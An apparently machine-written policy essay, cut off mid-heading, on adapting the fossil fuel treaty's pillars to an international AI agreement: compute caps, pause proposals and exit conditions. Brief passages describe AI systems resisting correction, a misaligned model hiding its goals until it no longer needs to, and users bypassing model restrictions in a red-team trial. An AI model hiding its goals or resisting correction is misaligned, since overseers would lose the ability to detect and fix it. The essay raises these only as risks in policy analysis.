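# Translating the Fossil Fuel Treaty's Three Pillars into an AI Agreement

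## The fossil fuel treaty proposal and its three pillars

The Fossil Fuel Non-Proliferation Treaty is a proposed international agreement to limit the production of coal, oil and gas. Its three proposed pillars are to end new extraction, phase out existing production on a fair schedule, and support the workers, communities and countries that depend on fossil fuels for income. Thirty states had joined the discussions by November 2026, but formal negotiations have not begun.

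The proposal could also serve as a template for an international agreement on artificial intelligence (AI). That agreement would need a counterpart for each pillar: a limit on making the most capable AI systems more capable, a plan for the hardware and models that already exist, and support for people and countries that lose income from the limits. Nobody appears to have published a full translation of the pillars to AI. Writing one first requires understanding what the fossil fuel clauses do and why they are worded as they are.

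### Why a treaty on production

Under the Paris Agreement, the 2015 UN climate treaty, countries publish national plans to cut their emissions, but the agreement does not limit how much coal, oil or gas anyone extracts. Peter Newell, a professor of international relations at the University of Sussex, complains in *Towards a Fossil Fuel Treaty* that it does not even mention fossil fuels. The International Bar Association's *Climate's coalition of the willing* counts only two outcomes of UN climate talks since 1995 that dealt with moving away from fossil fuels. Countries agreed in Glasgow in 2021 to phase down coal power that lacks carbon capture, and in Dubai in 2023 to transition away from fossil fuels in energy systems. AsiaOne's *Coalition to move away from fossil fuels presses ahead without Colombia* (2026), an Associated Press report, notes that the Dubai text had no binding timetable.

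Campaigners therefore want a supply-side policy, which limits the production of a harmful good rather than its use or emissions. Part of their case is that governments' production plans conflict with their climate goals. According to a consultation paper on the treaty, *Principles Consultations Background Paper 3* (2023), the world was on track to produce more than twice as much coal, oil and gas in 2030 as is consistent with keeping warming below 1.5°C. Nothing in the Paris Agreement forbids a government from promising lower emissions at home while licensing new oil fields for export.

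The Fossil Fuel Treaty Initiative, which campaigns for the proposal, compares supply and demand to the two blades of a pair of scissors in its *Fossil Fuel Treaty Theory of Change*. If some countries burn less oil while producers pump as much as before, the price falls and other countries burn more. Cutting supply raises the price. New mines and fields also run for decades, and owners have strong reason to keep them running once they have paid for them. The consultation paper argues that halting expansion now would spare workers and investors from depending on projects that must later close.

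Fossil fuels also come from a small number of producers. Newell cites a count by the researcher Richard Heede in which ninety companies account for two-thirds of the emissions that humans have caused. Newell's concern is the political power of these companies, but their small number also means that a limit on production would require monitoring far fewer parties than a limit on use. Similarly, a handful of companies train the most capable AI models, and more than a billion people use them.

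The obvious weakness is that when one country stops drilling, another can drill more. Newell accepts this, but replies that states which already restrict their production have a reason to want a treaty, because it would stop others from free-riding on their restraint. He adds that many of the largest private producers have their headquarters in the rich countries that he wants to act first. This second point does not apply to state-owned companies in countries that stay outside the treaty.

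### What each pillar requires

In the consultation paper, the non-proliferation pillar means "ending all new exploration and production" of coal, oil and gas. It does not cover fields and mines already in operation, so a country could agree to it and keep producing at its present rate until the deposits ran down.

Other versions are weaker. Newell's chapter proposes a moratorium that would begin in the rich countries of the OECD plus Russia, with other countries taking on commitments later. Climate models would be used to work out which reserves must stay in the ground. The pillar in Amnesty International's *Fossil Fuel Treaty* (2026) is to "create the conditions" for an end to expansion, which a government could arguably do with plans and finance while still issuing licences. Anyone who wants to copy the clause therefore has to choose between an immediate ban for everyone, a ban that starts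 with rich countries, and a promise to prepare for a ban.

The fair phase-out is the scheduled reduction of existing fossil fuel production to zero or near zero, at a pace that fits the 1.5°C limit. The pace comes from the carbon budget, the total carbon dioxide that the world can still emit for a given chance of staying below a temperature limit. "Fair" means that countries move at different speeds. In *What could a Fossil Fuel Non-Proliferation Treaty look like?*, Newell, Van Asselt and Daley propose putting most of the cost on those best able to pay, having the biggest polluters act first, and taking account of past emissions. They give end dates that depend on a country's wealth. They would also let the parties revise targets as the science changes, with a "non-regression" clause so that targets could only become more ambitious.

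The just transition pillar is the broadest. The Fossil Fuel Treaty Initiative's *Values and Ideals for a Fossil Fuel Treaty* describes it as fast-tracking renewable energy and economic diversification "so that no worker, community or country is left behind". This combines two tasks. The first is to supply a substitute, so that people still have electricity and transport, and the second is to support those who lose income when an industry shrinks, which is the narrower and more usual meaning of just transition. For fossil fuels the tasks overlap, since a region that loses a coal mine may gain a wind farm. An AI agreement would have to treat them separately, because whatever replaces the benefits of more capable AI will not by itself compensate a data-centre town or a chip-exporting country for its losses.

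### The pillars' origin in the nuclear treaty

The pillars are adapted from the three pillars of the 1968 Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT). States without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them. The five recognised nuclear powers promise to pursue disarmament. All parties keep the right to use nuclear technology for peaceful purposes, with help from states that have it.

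*Towards a fossil fuel non-proliferation treaty* (Newell and Simms, 2019) made the academic case for applying this model to fossil fuels. In Newell's later chapter, non-proliferation becomes a moratorium on expansion, disarmament becomes the managed decline of existing investments and infrastructure, and peaceful use becomes financial and technological support for developing countries that take up renewable energy. The initiative's briefing note, *The Global Just Transition Pillar of the Fossil Fuel Non-Proliferation Treaty*, also draws on the NPT for all three pillars.

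The fossil fuel treaty's pillars do not match the NPT's exactly. The NPT's first pillar bars states without nuclear weapons from acquiring them and lets five others keep theirs for the time being. In Newell's fossil fuel version, the states with the most production and the most money give up expansion first. Peaceful use changed even more, from civilian use of the same technology, such as nuclear reactors, to use of a different technology altogether. Newell also put just transition under his second pillar, as a condition of a fair decline, and the initiative later made it a separate pillar.

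An AI version would therefore adapt the NPT's pillars a second time, and its drafters could return to the NPT wherever the fossil fuel version fits AI badly. On peaceful use, for example, they could permit safe uses of the same technology, as the NPT does, or promote a substitute, as the fossil fuel treaty would.

The fossil fuel treaty would restrict a profitable civilian industry, whereas the NPT restricts weapons that no government relies on for revenue. Oil and gas have customers nearly everywhere, shareholders, large workforces, and states whose public finances depend on them. The agenda of the treaty's supporters reflects this. The Fossil Fuel Treaty Initiative's *Coalition of countries call for Santa Marta Conference to recognise need* (2026) records that ministers at their April 2026 meeting discussed a transition fund, a facility to resolve debts, a club of importers and exporters,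 and the legal claims that investors can bring against a state that cancels a project. The NPT has no equivalent of these.

Like fossil fuels, AI has private developers, paying customers, and investors and governments that count on growth. In other respects it is closer to nuclear weapons, because a lead in AI may bring military advantage and a single dangerous system could cause a catastrophe, whereas one more oil field adds only a little to cumulative emissions.

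### History, membership and the missing draft

*Our Mission and History*, the treaty initiative's own account, traces the idea to the Suva Declaration of 2015, in which leaders meeting in Fiji called for talks on an international moratorium on expanding fossil fuel extraction, especially new coal mines. In the Lofoten Declaration, written in Norway in 2017, academics and activists said that wealthy producers should be the first to stop developing new sources. They were already discussing the treaties on landmines and nuclear weapons as models. The initiative started in 2019. In 2022, at the United Nations, Vanuatu became the first country to call for the treaty.

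Thirteen states, most of them small islands, belonged to the group by May 2024. Cambodia became the eighteenth at COP30, the UN climate summit of late 2025. The Turkish news agency Anadolu reported in *Fosil yakıt kullanımını sonlandırmak için uluslararası girişime katılan ülke sayısı 30'a çıktı* that the number had reached 30 by 18 November 2026. It lists Saint Vincent and the Grenadines, Guatemala, Panama, Nepal, Kenya and Ghana among the newest members. Four of those six had attended the April meeting as observers. Members take part in discussions about a treaty and support the aim of negotiating one, but joining creates no legal duty to produce less fossil fuel.

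Few members are significant producers. Colombia exports coal and oil, Pakistan produces gas and coal, and Timor-Leste and Ghana have offshore oil and gas. In April 2026 the initiative called Colombia the bloc's largest fossil fuel producer, so the United States, China, Russia and Saudi Arabia were outside it then. Anadolu names none of these four among the newer members.

Colombia's position is now in doubt. President Abelardo de la Espriella took office in August 2026 and promised to revive oil and gas exploration, which the previous government had stopped licensing. In November Ireland's climate department confirmed that Colombia had withdrawn from the wider coalition of countries that grew out of a conference in the Colombian city of Santa Marta, AsiaOne reported. AsiaOne's report does not mention the treaty group, which is a separate body, and Anadolu gives no full list of the thirty,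 so it is unclear whether Colombia has left both. If it has, the treaty group has lost its largest producer and the member whose example would have influenced others most.

There appears to be no draft treaty text. The Fossil Fuel Treaty Initiative's *Progress* page divides the process into five phases and places current work in the second, building a bloc of first movers. A formal mandate to negotiate would come next, followed by negotiations, which the initiative expects to take 12 to 24 months.

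The closest thing to a draft is *Treaty Options Papers*, a set of six briefings that Derler, van Asselt and colleagues wrote for the initiative. They cover scope, principles, commitments, transparency, compliance and ways to start negotiations. In each, the researchers search existing treaties for clauses that a fossil fuel treaty might borrow. The scope paper, for example, discusses which parts of the supply chain the treaty should cover, from exploration and finance to trade and consumption, and whether duties could extend to companies. The paper on commitments distinguishes duties of conduct (to make an effort) from duties of result (to reach a number). Its options include prohibitions on new mines and fields, production targets, taxes, and trade measures against countries outside the treaty. The researchers deliberately make no recommendations, so someone using the papers as a model for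 an AI agreement would have a list of options but no finished wording to adapt.

### Santa Marta and COP31

UN climate talks work by consensus, which in practice lets one country block a decision. In December 2024, the treaty group decided to hold its own conferences. Colombia and the Netherlands hosted the first in Santa Marta in April 2026, and 57 countries attended, far more than belong to the treaty group. Mongabay's *Santa Marta report by 57 nations defines rapid fossil fuel transition path* (2026) puts the 57 countries' share at roughly 30% of global energy demand and about 20% of supply. The organisers wanted open discussion and did not ask for binding commitments.

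Accounts differ on how much support the treaty won at Santa Marta. The initiative said in *Santa Marta Conference* (2026) that the final report, published in June, recognised the need for an international mechanism, and that 80% of participating sectors had called for one. Those sectors include groups other than governments, and a mechanism need not be a treaty. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin, which is outside the campaign, describes the treaty in its *Summary report, 28–29 April 2026* (2026) as one of many solutions under discussion, backed by some states and some civil society and Indigenous leaders. Tuvalu and Ireland will lead the second conference in July 2027. The initiative's *COP31* page presents the Santa Marta process as the place where the bloc can advance a formal negotiating mandate.

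Meanwhile, COP31, the November 2026 UN climate summit in Antalya, Turkey, ended without a cover decision, the overall political agreement that normally closes such a meeting. Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026) reports that in the final hours the EU, the UK and several climate-vulnerable countries rejected the proposed "Antalya pact", which lacked clear references to curbing fossil fuels or scaling up climate finance. In *COP31 deadlock on fossil fuels and finance*, the initiative accused developed countries, and the EU in particular, of blocking finance and a planned just transition mechanism while demanding language on fossil fuels that they had no serious plans to honour. Both accounts support the campaign's argument that consensus talks will not limit production. They also show how hard it is to agree on finance, even among governments that say they want a transition.

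### The AI side: models, chips and computing power

A current AI model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, and a program that uses them to turn an input into an output. Training produces the weights. The developer starts with random weights, runs huge amounts of text and other data through the model, measures how far off its predictions are, and adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the error. This process is repeated an enormous number of times. Post-training is further training that adapts or strengthens the model after the main run, for instance on problems whose answers a computer can check. Inference is running the finished model, as when a chatbot answers a question.

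Whoever has a copy of the weights can run the model on suitable hardware. With an open-weight model, anyone can download that copy.

Nearly all of this work is multiplication and addition. One such operation is a FLOP, and the size of a training run is its total number of FLOP. For common designs a rule of thumb gives

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where C is the total FLOP, N the number of weights and D the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. A model with one trillion weights, trained on 17 trillion tokens, needs about 10^26 FLOP. An Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip, can do at best about 10^15 FLOP per second, and perhaps 40% of that in a real training run. A single chip would need almost 8,000 years. A hundred thousand of them would need about a month. Because chips differ in speed, analysts often count computing capacity in H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that would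 do the same work.

The arithmetic shows why frontier training needs large data centres. The chips must constantly exchange partial results, so they need very fast connections and usually sit at one site or a few closely linked ones. With cooling and networking, 100,000 H100s draw about 150 megawatts. A site of that size is about as hard to hide as an oil field, which is the main physical reason to think a production limit could work for AI.

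Running a model takes much less computing power than training it. Inference needs roughly 2 × N FLOP per token, so a reply of 1,000 tokens from the same model takes about one fifty-billionth of the computation used in training, and a few dozen chips are enough to hold the model and serve some users. The comparison with oil starts to fail here, because a barrel of oil burns once, while a trained model is a file that people can copy and reuse without limit. Training a model of a given capability also takes less computing power as algorithms improve. A fixed limit on FLOP would therefore allow more capable models each year, whereas no similar trend reduces the carbon released by burning a tonne of coal.

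### Fossil terms and their candidate counterparts

In the table, frontier scaling means making the most capable general AI systems more capable, mainly by training them with more computing power. A wind-down, the AI counterpart of the phase-out, is a planned reduction in existing AI hardware, models or uses. An exit condition is a stated test or date for relaxing or ending an agreement's limits. The fossil column follows the proposals of the initiative and of Newell and his co-authors. The AI column contains drafting proposals with no single published source, and where it lists several candidates, a drafter would have to choose among them.

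| Fossil fuel treaty | Candidate AI counterparts | Where the match is loose |
|---|---|---|
| Coal, oil and gas | The most capable general AI models, or the computing power that produces them | People can copy a model at almost no cost |
| Carbon budget | A ceiling on capability, on estimated risk or on computing power | AI has no agreed physical quantity that tracks the harm |
| Tonnes and barrels produced | FLOP for training runs, H100-equivalents for hardware | Better algorithms change what a FLOP can achieve |
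| New exploration, mines and fields | New frontier training runs, large data centres or chip factories | Post-training can strengthen a model without a new main run |
| Existing production | Chips already installed, models already released, or particular uses | Copies of weights may be beyond recall |
| Phase-out | Wind-down | A freeze at the present level may be enough |
| Renewable energy | Specialised AI systems, or general models at a permitted level of capability | The substitute may itself be AI |
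| Workers, communities and states that depend on fossil income | AI and chip workers, data-centre regions, chip exporters and investors | Some of the losses are gains that people only expected |
| Wealthy producers act first | The states that host the leading developers and chip makers act first | Rivals may refuse to move before each other |
| Public registry of extraction sites | Register of AI chips, data centres and large training runs | Chips are movable and oil fields are not |
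| Non-regression clause | Exit condition | Limits on AI might loosen once safety improves |

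## Choosing the goal: what replaces the carbon budget

Campaigners for the fossil fuel treaty use the same calculation to justify banning new fields and closing old ones early. They start from a temperature limit and calculate what share of existing coal, oil and gas must stay in the ground. An AI agreement needs a comparable reason for setting its limit at a particular level and keeping it there for a particular time.

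### From a temperature limit to closed fields

In the Paris Agreement, governments promised to hold warming well below 2°C and to try to limit it to 1.5°C. These limits were a political choice, but scientists can convert them into tonnes of carbon dioxide because warming rises roughly in proportion to the total that people have emitted. According to the Global Carbon Project's *Fossil CO2 emissions decrease in 2026* (2026), the world can emit another 150 billion tonnes before warming reaches 1.5°C. It will emit about 43.3 billion tonnes in 2026, and at that rate the budget would last about three and a half years.

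A higher temperature limit allows a larger carbon budget. The Global Carbon Project estimated the budgets as of January 2026 at 170 billion tonnes for 1.5°C, 525 billion for 1.7°C and 1,055 billion for 2°C. Each extra tenth of a degree therefore adds about 177 billion tonnes throughout that range.

The budget also depends on how much risk of missing the target governments will accept. Climate Change Tracker's *Current Remaining Carbon Budget and Trajectory* (2026) gives 130 billion tonnes for a 50% chance of staying below 1.5°C and 30 billion for an 83% chance. The world had emitted about 42 billion tonnes since the previous year's estimate, which was also 130 billion. The estimate did not fall because scientists had found less warming than they expected. Estimates differ by tens of billions of tonnes, but researchers agree on the unit and on how to improve the figure.

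The next step compares the budget with the fuel that companies are already set up to extract. For *Existing fossil fuel extraction would warm the world beyond 1.5 °C* (2022), Trout, Muttitt and colleagues combined a commercial model of 25,000 oil and gas fields with new data on coal mines in nine countries. They counted only sites in operation or under construction, and estimated that burning everything in them would release 936 billion tonnes. Trout (2023), in *Shut Down 60% of Existing Fossil Fuel Extraction*, a briefing for the campaign group Oil Change International, revised the total to 915 billion tonnes from the start of 2023. The share that must stay in the ground is

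1 − B / R

where B is the remaining carbon budget and R is the carbon in developed fields and mines. With the 2023 budget of 380 billion tonnes, that gives 58%. With the present 150 billion and the same reserves, it gives 84%. Even if companies had opened no new sites since 2023, so that about 150 billion tonnes of the reserves were already gone, the share would still be about 80%. These figures leave no room for emissions from deforestation, which use up some of the budget too.

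Early closure follows from R being larger than B. The ban on new fields needs a further argument, since a government could in principle open one cheap new field and close two old ones. Part of that argument comes from *No new fossil fuel projects*, in which Green, Bois von Kursk and Pye (2024) found that existing fields, mines and plants can meet energy demand in representative scenarios for 1.5°C without new ones. The other part of the argument is political. In Energi Media's *Make new fossil fuel projects taboo to meet Paris goals*, Bois von Kursk says that closing an existing field is much harder than preventing a new one. Every new field adds to a task that governments already find difficult. He calls a ban on new projects necessary but not sufficient.

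### When warming passes the limit

The Indicators of Global Climate Change's *Summary of Key Findings* (2026) reports that human-caused warming reached 1.37°C in 2025 and is rising by about 0.27°C per decade, and projects that it will reach 1.5°C around 2030. In October 2026 the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) called a breach of 1.5°C unavoidable. Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026) reports that even in UNEP's lowest scenario, warming peaks at 1.7–1.8°C around mid-century before it falls. That scenario requires emissions cuts of 18% by 2030 and 45% by 2035, while current pledges would deliver cuts of 5–8% and 11–15%.

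Once the budget is used up, B in the formula falls to zero and then becomes negative. All the fuel left in existing fields should then stay in the ground, and someone must later remove the CO2 from whatever people burn anyway. At 177 billion tonnes of CO2 per tenth of a degree, returning to 1.5°C from 1.7 or 1.8°C would mean removing roughly 350 to 530 billion tonnes. The Global Carbon Project found that, excluding forest planting, a year of removal at the present rate offsets less than 30 minutes of fossil emissions. Argus Media reports that UNEP doubts removal could reverse more than a few tenths of a degree of warming this century, even if it grows at an optimistic rate.

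Treaty drafters could switch to a higher temperature limit, but the clauses would weaken. At 1.7°C, the January 2026 budget implies leaving about 43% of developed reserves unburned. At 2°C, with a 50% chance of staying below it, the budget is larger than the reserves, so the budget alone would require no early closures and would leave room for some new fields. Trout's 2°C case includes closures only because it requires an 83% chance of staying below the limit, which would leave 15% of developed reserves in the ground.

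UNEP's head, Inger Andersen, has kept 1.5°C as the goal and told journalists that the world must now approach it "from above", according to Al-Monitor (2026). This is probably the better course for the treaty. The case for limiting production still holds after warming passes 1.5°C, because every further tonne emitted does damage.

### Why AI has no budget

Supporters of a limit on AI worry most about loss of control, in which a system becomes capable enough to resist correction and people cannot regain power over it. A single system might be enough to cause this if it passed a certain level of capability, below which no system could. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) acknowledges that nobody knows what scale of training would produce particularly dangerous capabilities. This draft treaty comes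 from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a US nonprofit that has long warned about such systems. Even if researchers knew the dangerous scale, a limit on computing power based on it would soon be too high, because better algorithms would produce the same capabilities with less computing power.

Countries can divide a carbon budget, bargain over fair shares, and make up for one another's excesses because a tonne of carbon dioxide has the same effect wherever it comes from. A dangerous threshold in AI development can't be shared out this way, since if any one developer crosses it, the others' restraint may not prevent the harm. Delay also matters more for AI. If countries miss the 1.5°C target, they can still stop warming at 1.7°C, but there may be no chance to correct the mistake of building an uncontrollable AI system.

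The contrast is only partial. The climate has thresholds too, since overshooting 1.5°C risks irreversible changes such as the loss of ice sheets and coral reefs. And because the AI threshold is unknown, the risk of crossing it rises gradually with capability. If F(c) is the probability that the dangerous threshold lies at or below capability c, governments could pick a maximum, say 1%, and forbid any system for which F(c) exceeds it. On paper this resembles a carbon budget, which is also calculated for a given probability of staying within a temperature limit.

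F is hard to estimate. Scher and colleagues write that many experts put the chance of human extinction from future AI at around 10%. They also cite the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who gave a 20% probability of catastrophe, and Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, who gave a range of 10–25%. These are judgements about AI as a whole, so a regulator can't use them to work out how much risk the next model adds.

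Climate scientists can also correct their estimates each year against measured temperatures. For an AI developer, training a stronger model without disaster may be only weak evidence that the threshold lies higher. In an interview published by Rodriguez and Cox (2026), former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo explains that a capable system with the wrong goals might recognise that it has them and hide the fact until it no longer needs to.

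### Harms that do build up

Job loss looks more like carbon, because it grows as companies put AI to more uses and no single model causes all of it. Fraud and other misuse also grow with use. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) cites a count of 370 AI incidents in 2025, of which 211 involved malicious actors. A drafter who cares most about such harms might try to set a budget for them.

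That budget would have to cover the use of AI, since these harms come largely from running models that already exist, so a ban on frontier scaling would do much less about them. In July 2026, the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that Kokotajlo heads, published "AI 2040: Plan A", a scenario in which governments pause AI at the level of top human experts, yet only 8% of Americans still have jobs by 2036–37. Kokotajlo argues that even if AI stayed at today's level, it would change society over 20 years about as much as the internet has.

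Speed also matters more for jobs than for carbon. Carbon dioxide stays in the air for centuries, while a displaced worker may retrain or live on a public payment, and a region can absorb job losses over twenty years that would ruin it if they came in two. A limit on the rate of change, with compensation, therefore suits this harm better than a fixed total. Plan A includes such a limit, with countries using tradable permits for computing power to cap economic growth at one doubling a year. This is the closest any of these proposals comes to carbon policy, but the cap had to be chosen without a measurement of how much change society can tolerate.

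Scher and colleagues see unemployment, war, misuse and oppression as large risks of AI, but they think humanity could probably survive them. They therefore aim their draft at superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. Someone more worried about unemployment than extinction would want a different agreement.

One cumulative quantity, the world's stock of AI chips, does bear on loss of control. Kokotajlo says in the Rodriguez and Cox interview that if a deal collapsed after some years, the race would restart with perhaps ten or a hundred times as much computing power as before. A limit on training that let chips accumulate could therefore make the deal's collapse more dangerous.

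### A halt until safety is shown

The MIRI draft would halt progress towards superintelligence until developers can proceed safely, which MIRI thinks could take decades. It would cap the scale of training and forbid some research, but people could keep using current AI.

Scher and colleagues argue that nobody is on track to solve alignment, which means making an AI system reliably pursue the goals that people intend. A modern AI's behavior comes from training, so engineers cannot read its weights to confirm what it will do in a new situation. Developers still cannot stop users from bypassing a model's restrictions, which should be far easier than solving alignment. Scher and colleagues also argue that the halt must be global. They estimate that a pause by the United States alone might gain six months before a Chinese company caught up, and that a pause by both countries without global enforcement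 might gain perhaps a couple of years.

Tens of thousands of people signed the superintelligence statement of October 2025, which makes a shorter demand. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus" that it can be done safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in". Public support is a separate requirement because voters could still refuse a system that engineers had proved safe.

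A halt can work without anyone knowing where the danger threshold is. But it depends on someone declaring that the danger has passed, and if experts never agree, a temporary halt becomes permanent without anyone having chosen that. Scher and colleagues concede that a halt would also forgo benefits, cause losses for industry and financial markets, create some risk of authoritarian misuse, and end the US technological lead. They consider these drawbacks smaller than the risks of racing.

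### A permanent ban on some capabilities

According to Finke, the physicist Anthony Aguirre holds that humanity should never develop AI beyond certain levels of capability. An agreement based on this view would contain no exit condition. This goal is closer than any of the others to the fossil fuel phase-out, which would also be permanent.

A permanent ban would probably have to name capabilities, because a fixed limit on computing power would not keep them out of reach permanently. Finke's candidates include systems that can copy themselves without human help, do a large share of today's cognitive work, or carry out cyberattacks at a certain level on their own. Such a rule would track the danger more closely than a limit on FLOP. But nobody has defined these capabilities well enough to stop a developer from gaming the test, and a regulator would have to judge a system before its developer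 had trained it.

The main objection to a permanent ban is that it would continue after the reason for it had gone. If researchers solved alignment in 2045, people would still forgo the benefits of superintelligence. Supporters can answer that alignment is only part of the problem. Superintelligence that obeyed its owner could help that owner seize a country, and Kokotajlo cites this danger as a reason for Americans to want a deal. Even a "permanent" ban could also be lifted, because the parties to any treaty can end it if they all consent.

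### A slowdown or a set pace

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* announcement presents Plan A as a recommendation. In its scenario, the US and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The project calls for a "verified slowdown", with companies in several countries "scaling slowly and safely", according to Axios' *New warning calls for slowing race to superintelligence*. Kokotajlo's four principles in the interview are that governments should buy time, require developers to publish their research, let other companies and countries catch up with the leaders, and keep the progress reversible by destroying data centres built after the deal if the deal fails. If alignment remains unsolved, the pause can continue indefinitely.

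A slowdown offers governments growth as well as safety, so they may find it easier to accept than a halt. Even so, the authors put the chance that something like Plan A happens at 5–20%, and Kokotajlo gives a roughly 15% chance of total catastrophe if it does. That exceeds the 10% risk that Scher and colleagues call unacceptable, though the estimates come from different people and Kokotajlo thinks the alternatives are worse.

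In the comments on the AI Futures Project's announcement, critics who want a longer halt debated Plan A with its defenders. One critic argued that the plan would not stop researchers from finding an algorithm efficient enough to produce superhuman AI on modest hardware, and that governments should restrict the publication of such ideas. Defenders answered that the plan does try to slow work on algorithms, and that secrecy would make it harder for outsiders to judge whether a system is safe. One defender also said that a longer halt, which the scenario includes as "Plan S", might be better.

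Pacing is a milder goal. In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed the open letter *Pacing the Frontier*, which asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. Amodei opposes a general pause, but in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) he proposed US legislation that would require risk assessments and outside testing and let the government block risky training. Developers would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before letting a much stronger model help build the next one.

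A wait of 90 days per generation of models would do little by itself. Reaching Plan A's ten-year delay would take about 40 generations, and six generations would add 12 to 18 months. Kokotajlo doubts that three months is enough to solve alignment at any stage, because developers may have to stop several times and restart training with a different design. Amodei's proposal relies more on testing and the power to block, which could hold up a dangerous model for longer than 90 days.

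Pacing needs no exit condition, because it never forbids a level of capability. For the same reason, it has no real counterpart in the fossil fuel treaty. A rule that made companies wait three months between oil fields would slow extraction, but the companies would still extract everything in the end.

Pacing and a treaty may be compatible. Kokotajlo now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it. According to Finke, the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind said at the 2026 World Economic Forum that they favoured a slower pace but doubted an international agreement was feasible.

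### No international limit

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). The term means rules that end up serving the companies they are supposed to restrain. Sacks was criticising a domestic proposal, but the same complaint applies to a treaty, because established companies can afford expensive compliance that new ones cannot. The complaint is weaker against a fixed ceiling on training, which mainly binds the leaders and lets others catch up, as Plan A intends. Costly licences and assessments, however, could well protect the leaders.

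The broader case against any limit is that if more capable AI would speed up medical progress or raise incomes, people will die or stay poor while an agreement holds it back. Countries that want energy for economic development make a similar complaint about the fossil fuel treaty, but its supporters can point to solar and wind power. Supporters of an AI agreement have no ready substitute for capabilities that nobody has built yet.

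A simple inequality shows where the two sides part. Let p be the probability of catastrophe without a limit, q the probability with one, L the loss if catastrophe happens, and D the value of the benefits that the limit delays or prevents. The limit is worth having if

(p − q) × L > D

Someone who thinks a treaty would cut the risk of catastrophe from 10% to 5% should accept it unless the lost benefits are worth more than 5% of what a catastrophe would destroy. Someone who puts the risk without a treaty (p) at one in ten thousand will usually refuse. Others think the risk with a treaty (q) could be higher than p, because cautious countries would stop and reckless ones would take the lead. People's views on whether a treaty would work therefore matter as much as their views on the danger.

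Supporters of a limit reply that D is smaller than it looks, because companies could keep finding new uses for existing AI and a slowdown like Plan A would still bring faster growth than any country has known. "We're not exactly de-growthers," Kokotajlo told Semafor, adding that people must avoid the risks if they want the abundance. This reply works better for a slowdown than for a halt of several decades, which would keep many people from ever seeing the benefits of stronger systems.

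### Exit conditions

A fossil fuel phase-out ends at or near zero production, whereas under most proposals to limit AI, the limit would loosen once stronger systems are safe. The exit condition, which sets when the limit can loosen, therefore serves much of the carbon budget's purpose, because it determines how long the restriction lasts and what evidence would justify changing it.

Finke, a researcher at ETH Zürich, has studied this question in the most detail. The analysis assumes that the NATO countries and China have agreed to cap the computing power used to train an AI. The cap rises, probably in several steps, when a "relaxation condition" is met, and the agreement ends for good when a "termination condition" is met.

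Finke surveyed eight cases, including the NPT, the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, the Biological Weapons Convention and the Paris Agreement, and found none that states criteria for ending the treaty once it has achieved its purpose. Their termination clauses mostly cover time limits and early withdrawal. The fossil fuel treaty can do without criteria for completion, but for most AI goals negotiators would have to write them from scratch.

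Finke then proposes four criteria for a good condition. Accuracy means that it tracks the real risk, even when companies try to satisfy it on paper or opponents try to keep the limit in place. Verifiability means that everyone can tell when the parties have met it. Preservation of sovereignty means that governments keep enough freedom to change course. Precedent means that something similar has worked in an earlier treaty. Assuming that governments fear AI about as much as they feared nuclear war in the 1960s, Finke ranks accuracy first, followed by sovereignty, verifiability and precedent. The grades are qualitative judgements:

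| Condition for relaxing the limit | Accuracy | Verifiability | Sovereignty | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Medium | High | Low | Medium |
| Fixed time limit | Low | High | Medium | High |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| Absence of AI incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| Creation of a global AI project | Medium | High | Low | Low |
| Progress in preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
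| Conditions specified later | Not applicable | Not applicable | High | Medium |

Only progress in preparedness, meaning safety research and society's ability to cope, scores high on accuracy, but it is hard to define in a treaty. A council of experts could decide when there has been enough progress, but governments might weigh the risks differently. A technical test would be more definite, but it could mislead. In one trial that Finke describes, testers spent 3,000 hours trying to make an AI system produce harmful output, and none succeeded on all ten test cases. When the challenge was opened to anyone, several people succeeded on all ten within five days. A treaty that relied on the smaller trial would have loosened its limit too soon.

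The absence of incidents has a similar flaw. Weaker systems may behave well under the limit, but that is weak evidence of how stronger ones would behave without it. Someone who wanted to keep the limit could also cause incidents on purpose.

Finke recommends imposing the cap immediately and settling the conditions later. The agreement would run for five years, during which a new organisation would propose conditions covering rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and catastrophic social change. If the parties could not agree on the conditions in that time, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. Individual states could also withdraw in extraordinary circumstances. Finke's model is the 1985 Vienna Convention on the ozone layer, whose parties committed to research before they agreed on cuts. The AI agreement would start with the restriction because AI develops much faster than the ozone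 layer was thinning.

This seems a sensible way to start while nobody knows the answer, but letting the limit expire by default is risky. An extension would need agreement, so one government that wanted to resume could end the limit by refusing. When the threshold for harm is unknown, it would be safer to keep the limit in force until the parties agree on conditions for raising it. The NPT offers a middle course. It began with a 25-year term, and its parties extended it indefinitely in 1995. Governments would give up more freedom under either alternative, and some might not sign.

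The recommendation also deals mainly with loosening the cap. Even if the cap stayed the same, five years of better algorithms and data could take developers past the level of danger it was meant to prevent. An AI agreement would therefore need a procedure for lowering the cap as well as conditions for raising it.

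## Writing the ban on new frontier scaling

A ban on new fossil fuel production can apply to physical sites, such as new coal mines and oil fields. Each has a location, an owner and usually a government licence, so outsiders can count how many a country has approved. For the UN climate body, the UNFCCC, restraints on new licences come first among the policies that limit supply.

AI has no single object for a treaty to ban, because making the most capable systems more capable takes chips, data centers, long training runs and research into better methods. A treaty could ban new examples of any of these, but each choice would leave a different gap.

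### What "new" means

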